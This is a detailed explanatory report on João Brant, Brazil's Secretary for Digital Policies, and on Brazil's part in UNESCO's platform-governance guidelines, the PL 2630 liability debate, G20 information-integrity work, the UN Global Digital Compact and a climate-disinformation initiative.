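# João Brant in international digital-governance forums: UNESCO's platform guidelines and the UN Global Digital Compact

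## Who João Brant is and how Brazil is represented in these forums

João Brant is a Brazilian communication-policy specialist who has been the federal government's Secretary for Digital Policies since 2023. His office, the Secretariat for Digital Policies, is part of the Social Communication Secretariat (Secom) of Brazil's presidency. It deals mainly with digital platforms, meaning social networks, video sites, messaging applications and other online services that carry and rank users' posts. Brant represented Brazil at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, while it was writing its platform guidelines. Brazil raised the same subject in the UN's Global Digital Compact, the G20 and the UN climate talks, though Brant was more visible in some of these than in others. The work is based on three ideas: platform regulation that protects free expression, information integrity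 (the availability of accurate, consistent and reliable information, and the policies that protect it), and a larger say for developing countries in governing platforms and AI.

### Career and office

Brant came to government from activism, and he knew the UN's internet debates from the civil-society side long before he took part in them as an official. SET's *João Brant*, a speaker biography from Brazil's society of television engineers, names him as a co-founder of Intervozes, an NGO that campaigns for communication rights. His official CV, gov.br's *Currículo*, lists him as managing its projects from 2004 and serving as its executive coordinator from 2007 to 2012. He also represented Intervozes on the international council of a global governance project of the CRIS Campaign (Communication Rights in the Information Society), a coalition of NGOs that formed around the UN's World Summit on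 the Information Society in the early 2000s.

His training is closely related to the post he now holds. He earned a degree in radio and television from the University of São Paulo in 2001, a master's in communication regulation and policy from the London School of Economics in 2006, and a doctorate in political science from the University of São Paulo in 2018. Before finishing his doctorate, he advised São Paulo's city culture department and then served as executive secretary of the federal Ministry of Culture, its second-ranking post, in 2015 and 2016. In 2021 and 2022 he coordinated Desinformante, a website about disinformation.

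The CV also lists four consultancies for UNESCO between 2011 and 2022. He coordinated a study of media development in São Tomé and Príncipe, advised the government of Brazil's Federal District on the audiovisual economy, helped Ecuador and Paraguay apply UNESCO's indicators of how open and accessible a country's internet is, and worked on social networks for a UNESCO office in Europe. Brant had worked with the agency's people and vocabulary for over a decade before he negotiated with them, so where he and UNESCO agree, it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

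President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva set out the duties of the Secretariat for Digital Policies on the first day of his current term, in *Decreto nº 11.362, de 1º de janeiro de 2023* (2023). Under the decree, the secretariat makes policy on free expression, access to information, disinformation and hate speech online, media pluralism, professional journalism, children's rights on the internet, and media education. It carries out most of these duties "in articulation with" other bodies, such as the Justice Ministry on disinformation, the Education Ministry on media education, and the Culture Ministry on Brazilian content.

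In April 2025 the government added "information integrity" to the office's first duty, according to the amended decree published by the Câmara dos Deputados (the lower house of Congress). The government also gave the office a new duty, research and development policy to promote and protect that integrity. Brazilian officials had already been using the phrase abroad for two years. The list of duties doesn't mention artificial intelligence, which helps explain why Brant has said less of substance about AI than about platforms. The office is small, with 19 of Secom's 199 appointed posts in the current decree, up from 14 in the original.

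Brant probably still holds the post in December 2026, since the government's current term runs until early January 2027. The latest dated confirmation is an interview published on 20 September 2026, *Soberania digital vai muito além da agenda regulatória* (Bitencourt, 2026), which presents him as the serving secretary. The title quotes Brant as saying that digital sovereignty goes far beyond the regulatory agenda. Digital sovereignty here means a country's ability to set its own rules for the data, infrastructure and services it depends on, and to keep some control over them. In the interview he gave a positive account of almost four years of digital policy, despite resistance from the large technology companies and an opposition that blocked PL 2630, the platform regulation bill known as the "fake news bill", in the government's first year.

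The next term may bring a different structure. On 25 November, Queiroz (2026), in *Miriam Belchior ganha força para comandar supersecretaria digital de Lula*, reported talk inside the federal technology services of a "super-secretariat" answering directly to the president, with Lula's chief of staff, Miriam Belchior, as its likely head. Two days later, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula avalia criar ministério com foco em governo digital* (2026) described a possible ministry for digital government that would take in the state technology companies Serpro and Dataprev. Both plans are still under discussion, and as of late November, according to Queiroz, the government had neither formalised the super-secretariat nor defined its powers, budget or programmes. The priorities in Queiroz's account are data centres, critical minerals and the ecological transition, which are far removed from free expression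 and disinformation, so the reorganisation could leave Brant's office largely unchanged. But a government that centralises technology policy could also change how it separates that policy from platform regulation, and nobody has yet said how the two would be divided.

### Two processes, neither of them binding

Internet for Trust is the consultation and conference process that led to UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms*. UNESCO circulated drafts, collected comments from governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and held a conference in Paris in February 2023. *In a letter to Unesco, Lula highlights the challenge of guaranteeing freedom* (2023), from the Brazilian presidency's news service, Planalto, gave mid-2023 as the target for a final text, which UNESCO published in November. The Guidelines are not binding, mainly because UNESCO's secretariat issued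 them without a vote by member states. UNESCO's formal instruments (conventions, recommendations and declarations) go through its General Conference, where all member states sit, and only conventions create legal obligations, for the states that ratify them.

The Global Digital Compact is an agreement among the UN's member states on digital cooperation and the governance of AI. It began with an open call for written contributions, on topics that ranged from connecting schools and protecting data to regulating AI. Governments then negotiated the text among themselves, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact has more political weight than the Guidelines because the states approved its text. It still doesn't bind them, because under the UN Charter the General Assembly can only make recommendations to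 governments, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget. A state that ignores the Compact's clauses on information, or stays away from the AI bodies it provides for, breaks a political promise but doesn't break the law.

Both texts are therefore soft law, meaning that they guide states without binding them legally. Soft law can influence national law when a legislator copies a definition from it, a regulator uses it as a checklist or a judge cites it in support of a ruling. Planalto's account listed governments, regulators, courts, the media and digital companies among the expected users of UNESCO's text. This kind of text appeals to Brazil because a government that cannot get a platform bill through its own Congress can still help write the international text that the bill's supporters will later quote. The bill's opponents at home, however, are free to ignore that text.

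In a multilateral process, only governments decide, while in a multistakeholder process companies, civil society, researchers and technical bodies also take part in the decision. The Compact was multilateral at the decisive step, its adoption, although the UN consulted widely beforehand. The Guidelines are harder to classify because the consultation was multistakeholder but UNESCO's secretariat wrote the text.

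Brazilian texts tend to blur "multilateral" and "multistakeholder". In a letter to UNESCO's director-general in February 2023, Lula wrote that platform regulation "must be multilaterally coordinated" at the international level, then praised UNESCO's process for involving governments, experts and civil society. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) uses "multistakeholder" on almost every page of its contribution to the Compact, *Inputs to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), but also asks for internet governance in a "transparent, multilateral and democratic manner". In neither text does "multilateral" mean governments alone, so it is safer to look at who would take the decision than at the label.

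### Who speaks for Brazil

Formally, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates for Brazil. Its diplomats staff the country's missions to the UN and UNESCO and bargain over the wording when governments draft a text together. The decree on Brant's office lets it deal with international bodies on its own subjects, "in articulation with" the ministry. This allows specialists to supply the substance of Brazil's positions, and the specialists on platforms and information integrity are in Secom.

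Secom's lead can extend to signing agreements with other governments. On 28 March 2024, Brazil and France signed a declaration of intent to cooperate against disinformation. The foreign minister signed for France, and O Mundo Diplomático's *Combate à desinformação e educação midiática são temas de acordo* (2024) reported that the ministers in charge of Secom and of education signed for Brazil. Secom's lead has continued since then. In November 2026, Secom publicised Brazil's presentation of its platform rules at a global conference in the Philippines on dangers such as online sexual abuse and cyberbullying. It did so in *ECA Digital* (2026), named after Brazil's law on protecting children and adolescents online.

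Secom shares responsibility for digital policy with the Justice Ministry, though, which has its own National Secretariat for Digital Rights. The ministry's *Relatório de Gestão* for 2024 and 2025 lists coordinators for digital services and data protection and a director for online risk prevention. Much of their work overlaps with Brant's. Planalto named both Brant and Estela Aranha, then a special adviser at the Justice Ministry, as members of the delegation to UNESCO's Paris conference, along with a representative of the Attorney General's office, an adviser to Lula and a foreign ministry official. Aranha also spoke to the press there about platform regulation, Brant's core subject, in terms close to his, so a statement on it from a Brazilian official in Paris is not necessarily Brant's.

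Even more state bodies are involved in AI. Queiroz complains that the ministries of science, public management and industry, plus three state technology companies, all talk about AI with their own views and interests, so the government's statements on digital sovereignty clash. Queiroz is a polemical critic who favours a single digital chief. Secom is not among the bodies Queiroz lists, so a Brazilian position on AI is less likely to have started in Brant's office than one on platforms.

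CGI.br is separate from all of them. It is a multistakeholder committee on which the government holds nine of 21 seats, with the rest held by business, civil society and the scientific and technical community. It speaks in international forums in its own name, so it would be a mistake to quote its statements as Brazil's position, and a worse one to quote them as Brant's. In its contribution to the Compact, dated 28 April 2023, CGI.br wanted the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy, to be the main space for discussing the Compact and carrying it out. It also held that action against illegal activity online should aim first at the people directly responsible, whereas Lula's letter two months earlier had focused on the platforms and messaging services through which an anti-democratic campaign had spread. The two positions differ in emphasis but are compatible,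 since CGI.br also accepted that platforms may take measures of their own. CGI.br takes its own positions within Brazil too. According to the contents page of its *Revista .br* (2026), it proposed principles for social-network legislation after a public consultation.

### Whose words count as Brant's

Because so many bodies speak in these forums, it is easy to credit Brant with things other people said. The evidence about him comes in three grades, and each claim must be worded to show which grade supports it.

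In Paris in 2023, Brant told Planalto that the government wanted to have the debate by "connecting actions in Brazil together with this global articulation". He made the statement under his own name, so it is the best evidence for attributing the argument to him without further qualification.

A text that Brant delivered, or that his office drafted, is limited evidence of his own views, because official texts pass through many hands. The Brazilian Media Education Strategy, which the Secretariat for Digital Policies drafted and Secom published in 2023, is strong evidence of the office's priorities but only fair evidence of what Brant thinks about any particular line in it. Such texts are best described as ones he "delivered" or his office "drafted".

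People other than Brant have also stated Brazil's positions. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Lula called for platform regulation and more inclusive global governance of AI, according to Agência Gov's *No G7, Lula volta a defender regulação do ambiente digital* (2026). Brant's office works on platform regulation, and the call for more inclusive AI governance is close to one of the ideas associated with him. He may well have helped with the preparation, but without evidence of that, the position can be attributed only to Lula and to Brazil.

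Lula's 2023 letter to UNESCO falls near the border between the last two grades because someone read it aloud at a conference that Brant attended as a delegate. An official who reads out a president's letter is not its author. The letter is good evidence of what Brazil wanted from UNESCO, but it is evidence of Brant's own view only on points he has also made himself.

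## Platform regulation and free expression at UNESCO

UNESCO held its Internet for Trust conference in Paris from 21 to 23 February 2023, about six weeks after a crowd attacked the seats of Brazil's presidency, Congress and Supreme Court on 8 January. Faulhaber, a member of CGI.br, wrote in the trip report *Evento Internet for Trust* that more than 4,000 people took part and that Brant read President Lula's letter at the opening.

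Speaking for himself, Brant told Planalto that Brazilians were seeing "the effects of disinformation, hate speech, attacks on democracy". He wanted a global debate because this was a problem "that the whole world suffers in the same way". If the problem is the same everywhere, countries can reasonably share a set of rules, but some of the conference's critics thought the same rules would have very different effects in different countries.

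The delegation also worked on Brazilian domestic matters in Paris. Faulhaber describes several meetings with government officials about the proposal they were preparing for Orlando Silva, the deputy in charge of the text of PL 2630. Barbosa, another CGI.br member, writes in *Relatório de participação em viagem internacional* that the government also called a meeting for Brazilians from every sector who were at the conference. The delegation's schedule included the UN human rights office, Reporters Without Borders and Viginum, the French service that watches for foreign digital interference. This mix of domestic and international work reflected the connection Brant drew between Brazil's actions and a global effort.

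### The argument of Lula's letter

Brant delivered Lula da Silva's (2023) *Letter from the President of the Republic to the Director General*. In it, Lula wrote that platforms have spread knowledge and raised productivity, but that the benefits are unequal and a few companies and countries control the market and hold the power. He also wrote that disinformation during the pandemic "contributed to thousands of deaths" and that hate speech falls hardest on the most vulnerable.

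Lula's main evidence was the 8 January attack, which he called the culmination of a long campaign of lies against Brazil's institutions. He said its organisers had run the campaign largely through platforms and messaging apps, using a method already familiar from violence elsewhere. He argued that individuals have a right to free expression, society has a collective right to trustworthy information, and governments have to balance the two. He added that the few people who control the platforms should not be able to make decisions that put democracy at risk, and that the platforms' business model profits from users' personal data.

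Hence his conclusion. Regulation should protect both kinds of right and correct the business model, countries should write it openly and with public participation, and governments should coordinate it internationally. (He also asked that developing countries be able to act as sovereign agents in the data economy.)

Lula's letter overstates how strongly the 8 January attack supports regulation. The attack is good evidence that people used platforms to organise political violence, but it doesn't show which rule would have prevented it. Lula also didn't separate the calls to violence, which the law could already punish, from the lies that made people receptive to them.

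The collective right to reliable information also needs more support. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information but doesn't guarantee that the information will be reliable. The best legal argument for Lula's position came from an outside group, the Centre for Law and Democracy. In its *Note on UNESCO's Guidelines for Regulating Digital Platforms Draft 2.0* (2023), it argued that falsehoods interfere with people's right to receive information when there are so many that people can't tell what is true. It added that mass attacks on speakers, such as women journalists, silence them and deprive everyone else of what they would have said. This argument concerns large volumes of content and barely applies to an isolated lie, so it is a stronger case for regulating how platforms work than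 for regulating what people may post.

Brant has made the letter's collective-right argument himself. In slides dated 27 March 2024, *Integridade da Informação na agenda do Governo Federal e no G20* (Brant, 2024), he described information integrity as giving effect to the "collective or social dimension" of free expression and access to information.

The economic part of the letter got little response from UNESCO. Evangelista (2023), in *Relatório de viagem*, noticed a broad consensus at the conference that the platforms' business model drives disinformation, but found that the recommendations before UNESCO didn't deal directly with economic regulation. Evangelista attributed this to UNESCO's lack of authority over business matters, which seems right. UNESCO was therefore a poor place to raise Lula's argument about market power, though a natural one for his argument about expression.

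### From "regulating" to "governance"

UNESCO started the process in September 2022 and received more than 10,000 comments from 134 countries in three open rounds between December 2022 and June 2023. The Paris conference considered draft 2.0, which UNESCO had released on 8 February 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published second draft UNESCO Guidelines for Regulating Digital Platforms including content moderation* (2023). In its *Submission to the Third UNESCO Consultation on Draft 2.0 of the Guidelines* (2023), Access Now complained that the conference's high-level sessions included no real consultation on the draft, and asked UNESCO to issue a declaration of principles instead. ARTICLE 19 (2023), which campaigns for free expression, urged UNESCO to reconsider adopting the text at all.

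UNESCO replaced "regulating" in the draft's title with "governance" in the final version, *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* (2023). Global Partners Digital's *The final text of UNESCO's Guidelines* (2023) welcomed the new word because the approach had changed accordingly. Draft 2.0 described a single approach, co-regulation, in which the state sets a legal framework and self-governing bodies write and administer rules within it. The final text lets countries combine self-regulation by industry, co-regulation and ordinary law enforced by an independent regulator.

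A more important change concerns the content that regulation should address. Draft 2.0 covered illegal content and also "content that risks significant harm to democracy and the enjoyment of human rights". UNESCO dropped the second phrase, and the final text refers instead to content that states may restrict under international human rights law, which has an established legal test. Under Article 19(3) of the Covenant, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue one of the listed aims (the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals), and be necessary and proportionate.

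Some of the new wording has an identifiable source. Access Now had asked for a sentence on states' "positive obligations to protect human rights against unjustified interferences by private actors", and the final text includes it word for word, along with Access Now's references to legal certainty and predictability and to an "impartial and independent" judicial body. The Centre for Law and Democracy had suggested that the draft's phrase "illegal under international human rights law" should mean content that this law allows states to prohibit, and UNESCO adopted similar wording.

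Nothing comparable can be traced to Brazil. Brant's later account of PL 2630 resembles the rule that regulators should look at systems more than single posts, but that rule was already in draft 2.0 two weeks before he read the letter. The change of title, if anything, moved away from Lula's language, since he had asked for regulation. The addition closest to Brazil's interests is a clause encouraging cooperation among regulators and courts, including between developing countries, but dozens of governments could have wanted that.

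CGI.br has the strongest claim to Brazilian influence on UNESCO's guidelines. Faulhaber writes that the committee let a UNESCO director, Marielza Oliveira, into a closed workshop on platform regulation in September 2022, and that she used its work as an input for the conference and the consultation. The workshop took place months before Brant took office. The account is a CGI.br member's recollection, and Faulhaber names no passage that resulted from the workshop. Informal influence is still possible, because the delegation met many people in Paris, but no documented change can be credited to Brant.

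### What the final Guidelines contain

UNESCO asks states to restrict speech only as the Covenant allows and to disclose the number, type and legal basis of their requests to remove content. It also asks them to discourage their own officials from spreading disinformation. Under its guidelines, states should not shut down the internet, threaten platforms' staff with criminal penalties over moderation, or impose a general duty to monitor what users post. They also should not impose a general obligation to act proactively against illegal content, a clause that matters for PL 2630.

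Where a country regulates by law, UNESCO says the regulator should be wholly independent of the government and answer mainly to the legislature. Its members should be appointed on merit through an open process and, for a period after leaving office, barred from working for the companies they regulated. The regulator should have secure funding outside the government's discretion and publish a report every year. An independent body should review it periodically, and the courts should be able to overrule it. UNESCO says governments should consider this kind of regulation only if the authority making the decisions is independent.

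The regulator's job is to examine how platforms moderate and rank content. Decisions on whether a particular post is legal should follow due process and be open to court review. A regulator might ask why a platform's reviewers keep missing death threats in Portuguese, or whether its recommendation system shows the threats to more people, but it wouldn't order the platform to delete individual posts.

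Under UNESCO's guidelines, platforms have five responsibilities: to assess their effects on human rights, to follow human rights standards in design and moderation, to be transparent, to give users usable information and tools, and to answer for their decisions. Risk assessment comes first because much of the rest depends on it. A platform should assess risks before major design or policy changes, before elections, and in emergencies. It should also regularly assess risks to groups such as women, journalists and people in vulnerable situations. It should then act on what it finds, with senior managers responsible.

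On transparency, UNESCO wants platforms to disclose figures on moderation and appeals, the number of moderators and the languages they know. It also wants labels on content generated entirely by machines, a public library of political advertisements, and access to data for vetted researchers. The heaviest reporting duties may apply mainly to larger platforms.

When a platform finds content that the law may restrict, it can add reliable information, warn users about the content's origin, stop recommending it, cut off its advertising revenue or take it down, though a footnote makes removal the last resort.

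### PL 2630 and platforms' liability

Brant had set out his position on liability at a Supreme Court hearing on 28 March 2023, a month after Paris. The case concerned article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law (unrelated to Article 19 of the Covenant). Under that article, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. According to Secom's *Brazil asks for more accountability from digital platforms* (2023), Brant told the court that this "authorizes the omission of digital platforms". He argued that because platforms moderate, rank and recommend posts, they aren't spectators and should bear some responsibility for the spread of illegal content.

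Brant also argued against the opposite extreme, full strict liability, under which a platform would be liable for any illegal post whether or not it was at fault. He said this could have "equally negative consequences". A company facing that risk would treat every user's post as if the company had published it, which Brant said would harm free expression and access to information.

In his 2024 slides, Brant described PL 2630 as an attempt at a middle course. It would give platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to act diligently across the whole service against specified illegal content: crimes against the democratic rule of law, terrorism, encouraging suicide or self-harm, crimes against children, racism, violence against women, breaches of health rules and the mutilation of animals. Brant stressed that the duty didn't change what the law allowed people to say. Platforms would also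 report on systemic risks, the harms that come from how a service is designed and run, and on their efforts to reduce them. He compared this system to the European Union's. Platforms would share liability for posts that someone had paid to promote. No government body would decide on individual posts.

The duty of care did not cover disinformation as such. Platforms would deal with it through their work on systemic risks and through a code of conduct that they would write following guidelines from CGI.br.

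Much of this fits the Guidelines, but the duty of care is in tension with UNESCO's clause against a general obligation to act proactively on illegal content. The bill's defenders could answer that a duty limited to listed crimes isn't a general obligation, and that UNESCO itself expects platforms to reduce risks. I think that answer would hold only if the authorities judged a platform's overall diligence. If they penalised a platform for each illegal post it missed, it would have to scan everything to be safe, and the duty would become the general monitoring that UNESCO rejects.

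Brant's summary of the bill's main points also doesn't mention an independent regulator, which is central to the Guidelines. Keeping the government out of decisions about individual posts is a safeguard, but someone still has to decide whether a platform has been diligent.

Silva asked to postpone the bill in May 2023, when he didn't have the votes, and the Chamber didn't take it up again. The Supreme Court introduced parts of the same approach in June 2025, when it held article 19 of the Marco Civil partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content if they ignore a user's notice, but the court kept the requirement of a court order for crimes against honour, such as defamation. It also presumed liability for paid promotion and artificial distribution networks, and created a duty of care for a list of serious offences that includes anti-democratic acts.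 A platform breaches that duty through a systemic failure, and one illegal post isn't enough to prove a breach.

Congress passed ECA Digital in August 2025, and Lula signed it into law the following month. Platforms that children are likely to use must check ages, offer parental controls and, once notified, remove content that violates children's rights. The law is much narrower than PL 2630, and child protection attracted support that a bill about "fake news" could not. In his September 2026 interview with Bitencourt, Brant weighed both the law and the court's decision against the failure of PL 2630.

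### Two posts

One user might post a call for people to surround Congress on a given day and force their way in. Another might post the false claim that voting machines switched votes, without asking anyone to do anything.

Brant gave the Supreme Court real examples of both. One was a video from 3 January 2023 calling on people to besiege Congress. Meta's reviewers left it online after seven reports. The others came from a study by NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, which found at least 185 items on Facebook contesting the presidential election with attacks on institutions, 151 of them without a warning label.

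Lula's letter treats both posts as part of the same campaign. Draft 2.0 could also have covered both, since a false claim about voting machines arguably "risks significant harm to democracy".

The final Guidelines treat the call to storm Congress and the false claim differently. A state may restrict the call to protect public order if it has a clear law and the restriction is necessary. Article 20 of the Covenant, on incitement, wouldn't normally apply, because it concerns national, racial or religious hatred. The platform should stop recommending the post and can remove it if milder measures are not enough, but a court makes the final decision on whether it is illegal. The false claim is harder to restrict, because preventing falsehood is not one of the permitted aims. A government would have to show that the post threatened something those aims protect, such as other people's right to vote,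 and that restricting it was necessary. Otherwise, the response depends mainly on the platform's election duties, which are to assess the risk beforehand, support fact-checkers, issue public alerts and label political advertisements.

PL 2630 would have made nearly the same distinction. If the first post amounted to a crime against the democratic rule of law, it would have come under the duty of care, and the platform's failure to act on seven reports would have been strong evidence of a lack of diligence. The second post would have fallen under the code of conduct and the systemic-risk report. If either post had been paid for, the platform would have shared liability for any harm.

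The Supreme Court's ruling leads to a similar result for the first post, which falls under its category of anti-democratic acts. The court left election matters to election law, so the result for the second post depends mainly on that law. ECA Digital does not specifically address either post.

### The censorship objection

At the conference, two officials whose job is to defend free expression doubted that governments would respect such lines. Barbosa's report gives their remarks in Portuguese. Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, asked whether platforms should treat illegal content the same way as lawful but harmful content. She warned that letting governments regulate content leads to censorship, and said she had seen rules against content that is offensive to officials' image or uncomfortable for religions. She would have started by getting companies to commit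 to human rights as well as to their own policies.

Pedro Vaca, her counterpart at the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, was worried partly because he expected the Guidelines to become one of the world's main references on moderation. He thought open-ended phrases about harm to democracy could lead private companies to restrict legal speech, and that not all countries in the Americas had the institutions to apply the Guidelines as UNESCO intended. He asked what a rule about attacks on democracy would mean in a country that jails people for treason over a tweet.

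UNESCO's final text addresses the concern about vagueness well. It drops the phrase that worried Vaca, and the Covenant's test would rule out both of Khan's examples. The text can do much less about institutions. UNESCO says that countries must take the Guidelines as a whole and that regulation by law requires an independent authority, but it can't stop a government from copying the powers without the safeguards. Access Now raised this problem with draft 2.0, and the revisions didn't solve it.

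Brant's answer is to rely on existing crimes, keep the government away from individual posts and reject strict liability. That is a reasonable defence in Brazil, where courts can check both the government and the platforms, but it is less convincing elsewhere. The bill took its definition of illegal content from national law, and Access Now had warned that in some countries national law already makes legitimate speech a crime. A government of the kind Vaca described could copy the duty of care, apply it to its own treason law and truthfully say that it had not changed what people may say.

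Even in Brazil, the bill went further than that defence implies. Brant's slides also list a new criminal offence that would let the authorities investigate networks spreading disinformation. The person who posted the false claim about voting machines might have been unaffected by the duty of care but still faced a criminal investigation if prosecutors decided that the post belonged to a network.

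## Information integrity in the G20, the Global Digital Compact and the climate talks

Brant carried his argument about platforms into the G20 and the climate talks under the name "information integrity", which is also the Compact's term. His March 2024 slides said that the concept recognises the need to produce, supply and make available accurate, consistent and reliable information, and that for now it represents the agenda of fighting disinformation and hate speech. So the phrase was partly a new name for work his office was already doing. Santos (2024) reports in *Integridade da informação* that the government argued the phrase also offered a way past politically sensitive terms.

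### What the term covers

Brant credited the concept to the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had defined it in Policy Brief 8, a June 2023 paper, as the "accuracy, consistency and reliability of information". Brant kept these three qualities but also included getting such information to people, which gives governments more to do. Like Brant, the OECD paired the term with the fight against disinformation, in the programme of its November 2023 conference. According to Digital Watch's *DC-PR & IRPC* (2024), Maira Sato of Brant's secretariat said at the 2024 Internet Governance Forum that Brazil had since adhered to the OECD's recommendation on the subject.

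Suppose a false claim about a vaccine spreads in a small town. A fact-checker would test the claim and publish a verdict, a platform might remove the claim, and a media-literacy teacher would show pupils how to check where it came from. A policy for information integrity can include all three, but it also covers the town's whole supply of information, including whether it has a working radio station, whether health data are public, and whether a platform earns money by promoting the claim.

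The means Brant listed were regulating digital markets and services, providing media education, supporting public-interest journalism, and encouraging pluralism and diversity. Much of what he reported for 2023 was slow work of this kind. The government signed agreements with universities and federal institutes that could expand the public radio network from 41 FM stations to 135. A national media education week involved more than 54,000 students and teachers.

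Nine days earlier he had given foreign correspondents a slightly different list, according to the G20's summary of the interview. It left out pluralism and included public policies to distribute correct information to the population. The two lists are compatible, but distributing correct information mostly means more communication from the government, not the wider range of voices that pluralism implies.

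Brant's claim that information integrity puts the collective side of free expression into practice relies on a distinction from Latin American law. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 1985 that free expression has an individual side, the right to speak, and a social or collective side, everyone's right to receive what others say. But the court also said that governments can't use society's right to truthful information to justify prior censorship. The collective side is therefore a good argument for improving the supply of information, but not for blocking what officials think is false.

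### From the 2023 declarations to the G20

Brant listed several international agreements among his secretariat's results for 2023. Brazil joined the Partnership for Information and Democracy, which France leads, and a global declaration on information integrity online that Canada and the Netherlands had proposed. The declaration, from September 2023, describes an information ecosystem in which people can trust the accuracy of what they read and still encounter a variety of ideas. Paulo Pimenta, then the minister in charge of Secom, signed it for Brazil, and in December he signed a Secom-led joint declaration with Germany.

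The presidents of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, issued a declaration in the same month. Brant says in his slides that Brazil built it, so it is better evidence of Brazilian preferences than the texts Brazil only joined. Santos reports that the presidents agreed in the declaration on the need to protect people from false information, hate speech and other harmful content. That covers more than UNESCO's Guidelines, which UNESCO had limited a month earlier to content that human rights law lets states restrict.

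Brant was planning for Brazil's G20 presidency before it began in December 2023. On 14 November he gave a fifteen-minute talk at the OECD. The OECD's *Brazil's approach to information integrity* (2023) lists the talk as covering domestic and international perspectives "and the role of G20". Brazil then made information integrity one of four themes in the G20's Digital Economy Working Group.

His slides set the group four questions:

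- What approaches to governing online information integrity are available?
- What level of commitment should platforms meet?
- What expert analysis of disinformation policies and of platforms' business model would help multilateral talks?
- How can countries deal with the challenge of generative AI?

The question about the business model revived a subject that Lula's letter had raised at UNESCO with little result. UNESCO was to write two papers for the group, one on the state of the debate in international organisations and G20 countries and one on possible strategies. The G20 therefore got much of its material from an agency that had just finished its own platform guidelines.

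The group also held a conference in São Paulo on 30 April and 1 May 2024, with closed meetings on the first day and public sessions on the second. According to the G20's *Promoting information integrity* (2024), the organisers wanted to help participants in other international talks define the term and put it into practice. They scheduled the conference alongside NetMundial+10, CGI.br's meeting on internet governance, and opened it to countries outside the G20. The listed speakers included the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, a US State Department envoy, an official of Saudi Arabia's media regulator, and staff from Google and TikTok. Brant had told the correspondents in March that it was necessary "to combine domestic solutions with global solutions".

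In September 2024 the G20's digital ministers adopted a declaration in Maceió that defined information integrity as the result of an information ecosystem that gives people "reliable, diverse, accurate information" in good time. Unlike Guterres's wording, theirs includes diversity and timeliness but not consistency. They also presented information integrity as a way to reduce political instability, radicalisation and violent extremism, a link that Santos considers new.

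The G20's members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, whose governments control their media tightly. Getting them to accept the word "diverse" was an achievement. But the definition is unlikely to constrain these governments, because each can decide for itself what counts as reliable.

### The Compact's clauses

Governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact during the same months. At a consultation on 29 February 2024, Brazil's representative said the talks were overlooking the link between digital technology and the environment, and asked for joint work to understand risks such as disinformation and for responses based on scientific research. The source for these remarks is Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), an automatically generated summary that doesn't name the speaker.

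Brant's slides list the Compact's negotiation as part of the international agenda for 2024 but include no position on its contents. No public statement by him about its wording has been found. His office may have supplied Brazil's diplomats with ideas, but there is no basis for crediting him with any clause.

The Compact had a section on information integrity from the start. The first version, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* zero draft, already covered training for users, diverse information ecosystems and data for researchers. By July governments had nearly settled the final wording, as the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) shows. They promised to "work together to promote information integrity, tolerance and respect in the digital space". By 2030 they would also:

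- introduce media and information literacy curricula;
- strengthen independent and public media and support journalists;
- make fact-based, multilingual and science-based information easier to get;
- promote access to reliable information in crises.

They also called on platforms to be more open about moderation and recommendation algorithms, and to give researchers access to data.

Media education, journalism and pluralism are also on Brant's list, but he had taken the concept of information integrity from the UN, so the overlap is weak evidence of Brazilian influence. The Compact's section is thinnest on regulation, the first item on his list. It calls on companies to act but doesn't commit states to requiring it.

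In paragraph 35(e) of the final text, a late addition that suited Brazil well, states encourage UN bodies, working with governments and others, to "assess the impact of misinformation and disinformation" on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The paragraph doesn't mention climate, though climate action is one of the goals. The UN made the link later, when it planned how to carry out the paragraph. Its *Objective 3.6(e)* sets a first milestone of sharing research by the end of 2025, with initial findings on climate disinformation by COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém.

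The clause was missing from the 26 June 2024 draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), but an early form of it appeared in the 11 July draft. Brazil plausibly proposed it, given what its representative had said in February and what Brazil later did with the clause, but the drafts don't record who did. Outsiders had little chance to follow this stage. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) complained that the UN had not published the July draft. Its signatories understood that states had broken the "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline.

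The negotiators also changed a safeguard. In the zero draft, governments would counter disinformation "in a manner consistent with human rights and freedom of expression", but from June the section said only "consistent with international law". International law protects free expression, though a government that wants to restrict speech would probably prefer the vaguer phrase. Santos criticized the Compact for leaving information integrity vague, confining it to one section, never mentioning sovereignty and not addressing the unequal distribution of technology's risks and benefits.

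### The climate initiative and the Belém declaration

Brazil runs the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change with the UN and UNESCO. It launched at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, though some sources give other dates. The G20's *Brasil announces the launch of a global initiative to promote information integrity* (2024) reports that Pimenta had announced the plan at the São Paulo conference on 1 May, and some accounts treat that as the launch. Mongabay India's *Tackling climate disinformation is on the COP30 agenda* (2025) gives June 2025, which is when the initiative's fund launched.

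The email address of Brant's office appears at the head of the co-chairs' 2026 submission on deforestation, beside those of the UN and UNESCO. Brant also spoke in Brasília on 26 March 2025, when Brazil launched a network of partner organisations for its national chapter. Mustafa reports in *Brasil articulates network of partner organizations for information integrity on climate change* that Brant wanted COP30 to take up the subject and stressed the connection between platforms, democracy, disinformation and climate change. At the same event, Ambassador Laudemar Neto presented the chapter as a response to the Compact's commitment on assessing disinformation.

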